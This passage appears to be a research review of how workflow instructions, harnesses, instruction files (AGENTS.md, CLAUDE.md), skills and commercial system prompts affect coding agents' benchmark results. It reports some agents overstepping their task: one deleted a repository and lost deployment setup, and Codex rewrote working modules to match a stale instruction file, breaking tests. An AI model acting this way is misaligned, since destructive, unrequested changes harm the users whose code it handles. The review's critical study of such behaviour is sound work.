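A different argument for the map is that test-first instructions call for a new test of the requested behaviour, whereas a regression shows up in an existing test of something else. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark built on a tensor framework, recorded 19 failed runs by Codex 5.5 in which every test the agent had added passed but an existing test broke. Pointing an agent to the relevant existing tests should help in these cases, though Alonso and colleagues' data don't establish how much.

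The paper credits the map with making the agent more cautious, because the agent submitted no patch on 26 tasks with the map, compared with 14 under the plain prompt. But the agent also submitted no patch on 25 tasks when it had the instructions without the map, so the extra empty patches probably came from the instructions or from the 15-minute limit per task.

A follow-up tested the map with a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a short guide with instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests and run them. The resolution rate rose from 24% to 32%, but this was only a change from six to eight of 25 tasks. The agent gained four tasks and lost two, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. Neither condition caused any regressions, and neither used test-first instructions without a map, so the follow-up can't confirm the paradox.

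The guide came from an automated loop that repeatedly revised the tool and its instructions. Alonso and colleagues report that shortening the guide from 107 lines to 20 raised the resolution rate from 12% to 50%. This is not strong evidence against long procedures, because the loop scored its versions on ten tasks, where 12% isn't a possible score, so the two figures must come from different sets of tasks. The loop also kept whichever changes scored best on the same ten tasks, which favours versions that did well by chance.

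In the course project *Enhancing Claude 3.5 Sonnet Reliability on SWE-bench Verified*, Sheoran used a stricter instruction that told the model not to submit anything until its reproduction script passed. The model solved none of 27 tasks, compared with 10 of 50 under a plain prompt. But 18 of its 19 empty patches came with API errors, so the instruction may not have caused the drop.

### What a harness can enforce

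Sheoran's gate was still only text. Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues (2026), in *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering*, describe a system in which the models can only propose changes. A separate program, the engine, decides whether to apply them. At each step it does something that a prompt can merely request:

1. **Red:** A prompt can ask for a failing test. The engine runs the test and doesn't let the model write the implementation until there is a failure.
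2. **Editing:** A prompt can ask the model to stay within certain files. The engine checks each proposed patch for its format, its file paths and whether it belongs to the current phase, and only then writes it to disk.
3. **Green:** A prompt can ask the model to rerun the tests. The engine runs them after every change that it applies.
4. **Repair:** A prompt can ask the model to give up after a few attempts. The engine allows three, and stops earlier if the same failure recurs or a repair changes nothing.
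5. **Refactor:** A prompt can ask the model to preserve behaviour. The engine undoes a restructuring that makes a test fail.

Hasanli and colleagues give no success rates and acknowledge that the current version still relies mainly on prompts for many of its rules. An enforced order can even do harm if a test has the wrong expected value, because the test fails before the fix, as required, and the model then has to write wrong code to make it pass.

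### Revising the tests along with the code

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser arrangement on 455 problems, each of which requires writing one missing function in a Python repository. The agent has to submit a test file before it writes the function. The harness then runs the tests, returns the results, and lets the agent revise the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The agent can stop before its tests pass, and Qwen3-Coder sometimes did.

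| Share of 455 problems solved | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| New harness, no tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Tests first, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, only the code revised | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| No tests, code revised by reflection | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, code and tests revised | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

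Writing the tests first added only 1.5 to 2.9 points by itself. Gains were larger when the agent could also correct its tests. When the tests were frozen, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek did worse than when they reflected on their code without any tests, probably because some of the tests were wrong. Liu and colleagues had also seen faulty reproduction tests mislead agents.

The comparison with mini-SWE-agent is harder to interpret because the tools differ too. GPT-5 mini was already seven points ahead in the new harness before it wrote any tests, while DeepSeek was more than ten points behind. The full procedure used more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent, about a third more with GPT-5 mini but only 3% more with DeepSeek.

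Yu and colleagues also tried a prompt that only asks for tests first, on 224 short programming problems with ten samples each. Deleting the request lowered the success rate by 1.7 points for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Qwen3-Coder. These drops are small enough to be noise, although the rate fell for all three models.

In most of the remaining failures on the 455 problems, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's tests. If the agent's tests contain the same mistake as the code, more rounds can't reveal it.

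### Web applications with three degrees of control

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the test-driven cycle the harness controls. Agents built 20 web applications from written requirements. A second agent could open the finished application in a browser, click through each test case and report what went wrong.

Under the strictest control, the harness assigns one feature at a time. It starts the application and tests the new feature together with all the features it has already accepted. If a test fails, it sends the agent a report and has it attempt a repair, for at most five rounds. Under medium control, the agent builds the whole application first, and the harness then runs up to five rounds of testing and repair. Under the loosest control, the agent gets the testing tools and a description of the workflow in its prompt,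 and decides when to test and stop. The plain agent receives the test cases as text but has no testing tools or repair rounds.

The table shows the average score in percent. A test case that partly works counts as half.

| Coding model | Plain | Loosest control | Medium control | Strictest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.1 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 86.6 |
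| MiniMax-M3 in OpenCode | 72.0 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5, tested by Sonnet | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Sonnet gained 15.5 to 23.7 points, with the largest gain when the workflow was only requested. The agent ran the tests in every session under the loosest control, so enforcing that step would have added little.

Qwen3.5 showed no reliable gain when it also served as the tester. It often reported its own errors in operating the browser as application faults, and 56% of its test runs ended in a failure verdict, compared with 21% when Sonnet was the tester. Under the strictest control, the harness acted on Qwen3.5's verdicts and dropped nearly half the features after five unsuccessful repairs. Replacing only the tester produced three gains of 6.8 to 9.4 points, one of which was significant at the 5% level. Enforcing a step can therefore do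 harm if the check is unreliable.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the workflow instructions from that of the testing tools and repair rounds, because the plain agent lacked all three. With Sonnet, the test-driven versions also used 1.5 to 4.3 million more tokens per application. The repair loop used the same test cases as the final grading, so the scores mainly measure how well agents fix failures reported to them. Sonnet also did the final judging, which may have favoured the applications it had tested earlier. But MiniMax gained about as much with its own tester, so this probably isn't the main reason for the gains.

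### Requested and imposed checks compared

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder 30B in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One procedure required the model to audit its own patch up to three times, but between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. With this procedure, the model solved 184 tasks, compared with 189 in a single attempt, and used more than four times as many steps.

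In another procedure, the harness ran each reproduction script twice, once with the patch and once without it. A script that passed both times received no credit, since its result didn't depend on the fix. The check matters because the median test this model wrote contained no assertions. With this procedure, the agent solved 264 tasks, while a control that took eight samples per task solved 234 and used about twice as many steps. The procedure also steered the agent towards different parts of the code and different kinds of fix, so the double run accounts for only part of the improvement.

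Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. They used seven models, about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with three runs per task. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved with each method, and the cost relative to an agent without it.

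| Addition | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.9 points | 0.94× | +3.3 points | 1.08× |
| Same instruction in the user message | −1.1 | 0.93× | +1.2 | 1.03× |
| Harness rejects the agent's attempt to finish | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× |
| Separate model reviews the work | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× |

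The first two rows use the same text but differ by five points on SWE-bench. Models may give more weight to a system message, or differences of this size may be noise with so few tasks. Zhang and colleagues also chose the tasks partly by how the unmodified agent had performed on them. If they reused those runs as the baseline, some tasks will have been included because the agent failed them by chance, which would make every addition look better.

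An instruction to test can also cause damage. In one run with the instruction, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost part of the deployment setup it needed. The run without the instruction passed.

Rejecting an agent's attempt to finish forces it to continue, but the agent still has to find its own mistake. A reviewer can supply a test that the agent hasn't run. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 tested a search pattern and declared the task complete. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the IP address, which the pattern missed. MiniMax corrected the pattern and passed.

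## Instruction files and skills supplied with a repository

In the experiments described so far, the workflow came from the harness or from the researchers testing it. Many software teams now write their own instructions for agents in a file kept in the repository, which the harness passes to every agent that works there. The file covers how to build the project, which conventions to follow and what to check before finishing. Such files contain procedures much like the one in mini-SWE-agent's prompt, but also facts about the project that a model may have no other way of learning. Experiments on these files suggest that the facts help more often than the procedures, although several of the experiments are too small to support their published conclusions.

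### How the files reach the model

The two best-known instruction files are CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads, and AGENTS.md, which Codex and many other agents read. These files belong to the project's team, whereas the maker of the harness writes the system prompt and keeps it largely the same for every project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads the files at and above the working directory when a session starts and delivers them in a user message directly after the system prompt. It loads a subdirectory's file only when the agent reads something in that subdirectory. Each session starts with a fresh context, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two ways to carry knowledge over: CLAUDE.md files and notes that the model writes for itself.

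Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that Claude Code emphasizes the instruction file by introducing it with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex puts AGENTS.md in a similar user message, inside a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS, but without the capitalized emphasis. Both tools place the user's personal file before the project's file. The code itself reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a source file.

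A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with instructions for one kind of task, and sometimes scripts or reference documents. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses load a skill in stages. Its name and description are in the system prompt from the start, the body enters the context only when the agent activates the skill, and the agent opens the other files as needed. After maintainers added a rule to a skill, agents took the required action more often, but only about half of this gain remained when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the text.

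Many instruction files contain the kind of workflow that earlier experiments tested. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, counted rules about verifying work before declaring it done in 49.7% of repositories and rules about writing tests in 48.2%. In an average repository, about 53% of the statements in these files were rules, 30% described the project, and most of the rest were references, such as commands.

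### CTXBench: no file, a generated file or a developer's file

The SWE-bench repositories have no instruction files written by their developers, so the benchmark can't show whether developer-written files help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built FixedBench, therefore introduces CTXBench. This benchmark has 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file.

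Many of the original pull requests had descriptions with little detail and no tests, so an agent running GPT-5.2 wrote a task description and tests for each one. The team reviewed them all and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. The new descriptions are more detailed than ordinary issues, so an instruction file may have less to add. When the team rewrote SWE-bench issues in the same way, GPT-5.2's resolution rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%.

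Each of four agents attempted every task once with no file, once with a file it had generated using its harness's recommended command, and once with the developers' file. The agents also attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, with no file and with a generated one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Harness and model | Lite: no file | Lite: generated | CTXBench: no file | CTXBench: generated | CTXBench: developers' |
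|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered the average by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CTXBench (p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The only significant difference was between the two kinds of file, with developers' files scoring about 4 points higher than generated ones (p = 0.038), a relative difference of 7% according to the paper. This difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons.

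Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that instruction files don't improve performance is a fair reading of the results for generated files, but developers' files may still have a benefit that many teams would want. With developers' files, performance improved by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. Most of that gain came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, which improved by 7.9 points. The other three improved by an average of 0.5 points.

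The effect on cost is clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. All these increases were significant. GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the average increase on CTXBench. Its cost rose by half with a generated file, while the other models' costs rose by 11% to 16%.

### What the agents did with the files

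The cost rose largely because the agents did more work. All four agents ran more tests when an instruction file was present, and they generally searched, read and wrote more files. They also used the tools that the files named. Agents called `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the instruction, because a file that mentions `uv` usually belongs to a project that uses it. The increase in testing is stronger evidence because it was measured on the same tasks with and without a file.

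Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, even though the text was already in its context.

One follow-up came close to testing a workflow instruction directly. The team deleted the section on testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. On SWE-bench Lite, the cost fell by 16% and the resolution rate went from 54.4% to 57.7% (p = 0.099). On CTXBench, the cost fell by 21% and the resolution rate went from 68.1% to 66.7% (p = 0.80). Similarly, when Chen and colleagues banned new test files, runs became much cheaper and any change in outcomes was too small to detect. But a testing section also contains facts, such as the command that runs the tests, so deleting it removed those as well as the instructions.

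In another follow-up, the team deleted the documentation from the CTXBench repositories, including the example code, and left only the instruction file. Generated files then improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The test did not include Claude Code, and the paper gives no p-value for the result. Still, the most likely explanation is that a generated file mostly repeats the README, so it helps only when the agent can't read the same information elsewhere.

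### A smaller study with repeated runs

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran every condition three times but on far fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories, for 288 scored runs in total. The agent either had no instruction file, had the full AGENTS.md put in its prompt by the harness, or got a hint to consult a set of wiki pages. For two of the repositories, the wiki pages were 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md, so the wiki condition changed the content as well as how it was delivered.

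Claude Code solved 53.3% of the tasks without a file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex solved 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the wiki. None of these differences was significant.

Khatri puts the effect at less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. He got these limits by resampling a handful of tasks, most of which an agent either always solved or always failed. The limits deserve little weight, because in his simulation a true effect of 30 points would have reached significance only 57% of the time. He estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Going from three repeats to ten in his simulation raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which contradicts his claim that more repeats would barely help.

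Khatri's reading of the failures is more informative than the averages. He looked at four runs that had failed only a few tests and asked whether any fact in an instruction file could have prevented the failures. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built a whole compiler optimisation correctly except for one subtle bug. Khatri attributes these failures to a lack of implementation skill, which project notes can't supply. He then reran two of the tasks under all three conditions with both agents, and the AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass.

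One line in the AGENTS.md of `opshin`, a compiler, did seem to change how an agent worked. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average run was 23% shorter with the file. This result comes from a few tasks and isn't statistically significant, but the mechanism makes sense. Agents in the CTXBench experiment tested more because of their files, whereas this agent apparently tested more selectively because it knew the full suite was slow. Alonso and colleagues' test map was meant to help in a similar way.

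Khatri also tries to explain why Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files make agents faster, while Gloaguen and colleagues found no effect on success. He suggests that each team used one family of agents, and that a task near the limit of one agent's ability is often far too easy or too hard for another. His data support the second point, since 6 of the 15 shared tasks gave mixed results for exactly one agent. But the current version of the CTXBench study covers models from three companies, so his explanation can't be complete. A file could also easily affect speed without affecting success.

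### When the file contradicts the code

Instruction files go out of date. Xu and Wu cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories had never changed after the first commit. If a team switches from `print` to a logging library but forgets to update CLAUDE.md, the agent will still find `print` listed as the convention, even though every module uses the library.

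To see which one agents follow, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with such contradictions. Each project came with a feature request that left four or five choices open, such as how to report a warning or how to store an amount of money. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so that a model's general preference, such as one for logging, would favour neither side. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice in each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

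In the ordinary condition, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction between the file and the code in 79 of 80 final replies but followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working modules to match the outdated file, which broke the project's own tests in 17 cases.

In the other condition, the user's personal instruction file contained one extra sentence, an instruction to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of the choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

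Xu and Wu attribute this to how developers train models to rank their inputs. Because text on a web page or in a source file might contain a malicious command, models learn to give system and user messages priority over tool output. The stale line arrives in a user message and the code arrives as tool output, so the model follows the stale line. The added sentence works because it is also an instruction and covers exactly this case.

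The results fit that account, but Xu and Wu can't separate the effect of position from that of wording because they never put the stale rule in a tool's output or the current convention in a user message. An agent might follow "Use print" wherever it appears because it is a command, while existing code is only an example. Claude Code also didn't always give the file priority. For money and for configuration, it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices, perhaps because storing money in the wrong format causes real errors.

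Following the file is also sometimes right. A team that wants to switch from `print` to logging would put "use logging" in its file while most of the code still used `print`. An agent that notices the disagreement has to guess whether the file is out of date or describes a convention the code has yet to adopt. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. In a project halfway through a migration, the same sentence would probably make agents copy the old convention. Like the "abstain or fix" prompt in FixedBench, the sentence may change which error agents make more than it improves their judgement.

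For workflow instructions, the experiment mainly shows that a line in this position can strongly steer an agent, even against evidence the agent has read and reported. Xu and Wu distinguish rules that an agent should simply follow, such as running the tests before a commit, from descriptions of the code, which it could check.

### Large gains from skills on one benchmark and almost none on another

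In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields. (They are not the team behind *The Default Trap*.) They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task, with and without skills that people had selected or written. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points. Software engineering gained 11.6 points and mathematics 9.7.

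*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work and found almost no average effect. For each skill, a model wrote ten realistic requests that the skill should help with, along with tests for the results. Four combinations of model and harness then handled each request with and without the skill, for 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of tests passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills significantly improved results, two significantly worsened them, and 92 had no significant effect. Testing 98 useless skills at the 5% level would produce up to about five significant results, so some of those six may be due to chance.

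The results differ partly because the teams chose their tasks differently. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. Han and colleagues did not filter tasks this way. Han and colleagues' agents also started from a much higher baseline, but that explains only some of the gap. On the software tasks in SkillsBench, skills closed about 19% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with less than 2% in SWE-Skills-Bench. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks score partial success differently.

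Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* that skills change agents' behaviour but barely change their pass rates. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of 49 tasks from an earlier release of SWE-Skills-Bench, once with a skill and once without. With the skill, the pass rate rose by 0.3 points on average and didn't change on 45 tasks. On 37 tasks the model already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, so there was little room for improvement.

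They then had a program align the two runs of each task and record where they differed, such as when the agent edited a different file or wrote different content. The program found 696 differences and assigned 522 labels to them. The most common labels were for extra handling of edge cases that the skill lists and for text copied from the skill into a project where it didn't fit. Average token use was 1.91 times as high with the skill, but the median was only 1.09 times as high.

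These counts have no baseline. Two runs without a skill would also differ in many places, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare such a pair. Some labels require matching text from the skill, which makes them more convincing, but nobody checked the labels by hand. Skills plausibly do change behaviour, and other experiments support this. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), a model judge scored how well agents followed about 500 skills. Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100, and several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60. The team works for Tessl, which runs a skill registry.

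The largest individual effects in Zhou and colleagues' study also look fragile. One skill ended with a step to commit and document the work. The agent stopped after that step, skipped the validation it had done without the skill, and passed 80% of the tests instead of 100%. This could be an example of the problem Liu and colleagues noticed with partial plans, where agents seem to skip useful steps that aren't listed. But in the current SWE-Skills-Bench, with other models and requests, the same skill is associated with an average gain of 2.9 points. The two skills with the biggest gains in the earlier study, 18.2 and 14.3 points, show changes of −1.4 and +0.8 points in the current benchmark.

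### Missing knowledge and familiar procedures

The contrast may simply be because skills help when they contain something the model lacks, and do little when they describe what it would do anyway. The best evidence comes from a skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool. The repository's dependencies weren't installed, so an agent had to install them before it could run any tests. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini did so for only four of the ten requests and submitted untested code for the other six. With the skill, it installed them and ran the tests every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations installed the dependencies in nine or ten of their ten runs even without the skill, and the skill had no significant effect on them.

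This example involves a procedure rather than specialised knowledge. GPT-5.4 mini could install packages but didn't do so reliably, so a familiar procedure can be worth writing down for a model that tends to skip it. The same text may be useless for another model, or for the same model in another harness. With Kimi K2.6, the estimated effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between Codex and Claude Code, though many of those effects were close to zero and may be noise.

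The most helpful skill overall, for a configuration library called Viper, raised the score by 17.7 points. Every run with the skill used the library, compared with half of the runs without it. The models could evidently use Viper without the skill, but they had no information that the tests would favour it, because Han and colleagues had derived the requests from the skill. In an ordinary project, a model likewise can't infer a team's preferred library from general training, but a single line in an instruction file can supply it.

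Wang and colleagues found something similar when they studied rules that maintainers had added to skills. Compliance rose mainly for rules that named a command or path absent from the old version. On requests designed so that the new rule applied, blind judges rated the agents' final results correct about 10 percentage points more often. In SkillsBench, the skills with the largest gains contained scripts with tested default values, reliable data sources and exact file formats. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7.

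Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues, who classified what skills do for agents and found that 65.7% of cases were "procedural anchors" and only 4.5% were "knowledge injection". In the procedural anchor cases, the skill apparently steered the model towards one way of working instead of teaching it new facts. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, labelled only about 11 of their 522 patterns as a skill supplying a sequence of steps that was missing from the other run. The two teams used different tasks and definitions, so these shares can't settle how often skills help by guiding procedure.

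Knowledge and procedure are also hard to tell apart when the text comes close to a solution. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 first solved tasks, and its successful runs became skills for other models. Those models' pass rates on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, rose from 68.5–92.7% to 87.3–98.0%. But each skill came from a successful run on the same task that the weaker model then attempted, so we can't tell whether the model benefited from a fact, a sequence of steps or something close to the answer.

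Detailed instructions can do harm when they conflict with the task. Han and colleagues asked agents to create four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`. Without a skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. When given a skill whose template nearly matched the task but named a different folder in its first line, the agent used that folder and failed 14 checks. Both locations came from instructions, so ranking instructions above tool output can't explain the error. The template's close match to the task probably made its details easy to copy.

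Two skills in SWE-Skills-Bench consist almost entirely of workflow instructions, which prescribe test-driven development. One was associated with an average gain of 2.1 points, with changes ranging from −3.4 to +13.0 across the four combinations. The other, for the Java framework Spring Boot, was associated with an average loss of 4.0 points, nearly all of it from one combination. Neither effect was significant, but with ten requests per skill and one run per condition, a moderate benefit or loss could easily have gone undetected.

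## System prompts of commercial agents: additions, swaps and cuts

Instruction files and skills are added to a system prompt that the agent's maker writes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic revise these prompts as they release new models, and they can run far more tests than most academic teams. But they usually report a gain, or the absence of a loss, in only a sentence or two, without the scores.

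### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a prompting guide from April 2025, recommends three reminders for every agent prompt. The model should keep going until it has solved the problem, read files with its tools instead of guessing, and plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. OpenAI reports that the three together raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by "close to 20%", and credits explicit planning with 4%.

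The 20% could mean percentage points or a relative gain. OpenAI announced a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1. If that score includes the reminders, a gain in points implies a score of about 35% without them, hardly better than the older GPT-4o's 33.2%. A relative gain implies about 46%. The announcement marks gains in points with "abs" and the guide doesn't, which slightly favours the relative reading. Either gain is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but OpenAI published neither the score without the reminders nor the number of runs.

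Only the planning reminder prescribes a step in the work. The reminder to keep going may have mattered more, because a model trained for chat tends to hand control back to the user, and in an automated benchmark no user replies. OpenAI describes the change as moving the model from a "chatbot-like state" to a more eager agent. The gain from planning may not carry over to newer models. GPT-4.1 does no reasoning before it answers, so the reminder made it think in visible text. Reasoning models already think before they act without being told to.

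OpenAI also published the full prompt it used for its best score, which contains an eight-step workflow. The prompt instructs the model to test its code many times, describes insufficient testing as the "NUMBER ONE failure mode", and states that hidden tests will decide whether the solution counts. OpenAI gives no score for this prompt without the workflow, so outsiders can't tell how much the eight steps contributed.

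### A test-first line in Anthropic's benchmark runs

Anthropic used a much shorter addition in September 2025. According to the notes in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the model scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs of all 500 tasks. For these runs, Anthropic added two sentences to the prompt, instructing the model to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

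The notes don't give a score for the prompt without the two sentences. Ten more runs without them would have been enough for a useful comparison. Given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two sets of ten runs can reliably detect a difference of about 1.9 points. But that comparison would still have tested the request for many tool calls and the request for early tests together.

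Such additions also make it harder to compare models. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a tally of Anthropic's published results, lists 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 81.42% for Opus 4.6. The second figure is an average of 25 runs with a modified prompt, so the half-point gain could easily come from the prompt alone.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends a later instruction, which tells the model to report unrelated bugs instead of fixing them, and to commit tests only if the task asks for them or the repository already keeps tests for that kind of change. Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and committed test code fell substantially, "with no measurable change in task success", but again gives no figures. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on banning test files, though Anthropic's instruction is milder because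 the model may still check its work with temporary scripts, as long as it doesn't leave them for a reviewer to read.

### Opus 4.5 under two companies' prompts

*How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (Breunig and a co-author at the software company nilenso, February 2026) compared the system prompts of six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and Kimi CLI. The prompts of Claude Code and OpenHands were less than half as long as those of Codex and Gemini. More than a third of Cursor's prompt dealt with personality and steering. Kimi's prompt was by far the shortest and had no workflow guidance. The prompts were mostly extracted from running products, and many harnesses assemble the prompt from pieces, so the text might differ slightly in another session.

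Several prompts give the model the same instructions, such as not to write comments about obvious code and to make independent tool calls in parallel. Breunig interprets these as attempts to override habits from training. If so, an instruction in a commercial prompt often indicates what the model would do without it.

The pair then had Opus 4.5 attempt SWE-bench Pro tasks in the Claude Code harness, with either Claude Code's own prompt or the Codex prompt. The runs diverged almost immediately. With the Codex prompt, the model read the documentation and tried to understand everything before implementing the change once, whereas with the Claude Code prompt it tried something, looked at what broke and fixed it. This difference persisted over many tasks. Every combination of model and prompt solved all the chosen tasks.

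Breunig concludes that the model sets the ceiling on an agent's performance and that "the system prompt determines whether this peak is reached". The experiment can't support the second claim, because no agent failed a task and so their success rates didn't differ. If an agent fails a share f of similar tasks, the chance that it solves n of them in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With ten tasks, an agent that fails 26% of the time would have a perfect record about once in twenty attempts. The article doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how they were chosen. If the pair picked tasks that the agents had already solved, even a long perfect record would be weak evidence that they rarely fail.

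The change in behaviour is more convincing. Devstral-small, by contrast, did not change its order of work in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Opus 4.5 may follow its prompt more closely. But the pair replaced the whole prompt, including its tone and its rules on tools, so something other than the workflow instructions may have changed the order. A more informative test would be to run Opus 4.5 with Kimi's prompt, which has no workflow text, on tasks that Opus 4.5 solves about half the time, so that the success rate could rise or fall.

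### The shortening of Claude Code's prompt

Breunig's history of Claude Code's prompt shows that it grew overall, though it sometimes got shorter when new models arrived. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) records that Anthropic softened some of the wording in version 2.0. A strict limit of four lines per answer became a general preference, and an order to stop after working on a file became a request to confirm completion briefly.

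In July 2026, Anthropic removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) by Thariq Shihipar of its technical staff. He reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" but doesn't name the evaluations, give any scores or describe how Anthropic compared the two prompts.

Shihipar says the prompt changed because rules written to prevent older models' worst mistakes had begun to constrain newer ones. In transcripts of the company's own use, the team found requests in which the system prompt, a skill and the user gave conflicting instructions about code comments, and the model had to work out which to follow. The old prompt set a default of no comments and a maximum of one short line. The new one instructs the model to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding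 code.

He has made similar points in public talks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes him as saying that the new models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Willison, a software developer who took notes on a conversation with Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu, adds that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of results.

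Anthropic kept some of the instructions it removed from the prompt. It moved the detailed instructions on verification and code review into skills, and the instructions about tools into the tool descriptions. For verification, the evaluation therefore compared a procedure that was always in the context with one that the model could fetch. It doesn't show what happens when the model has no such procedure. Wang and colleagues' study suggests that agents may also fail to load a skill when they need it.

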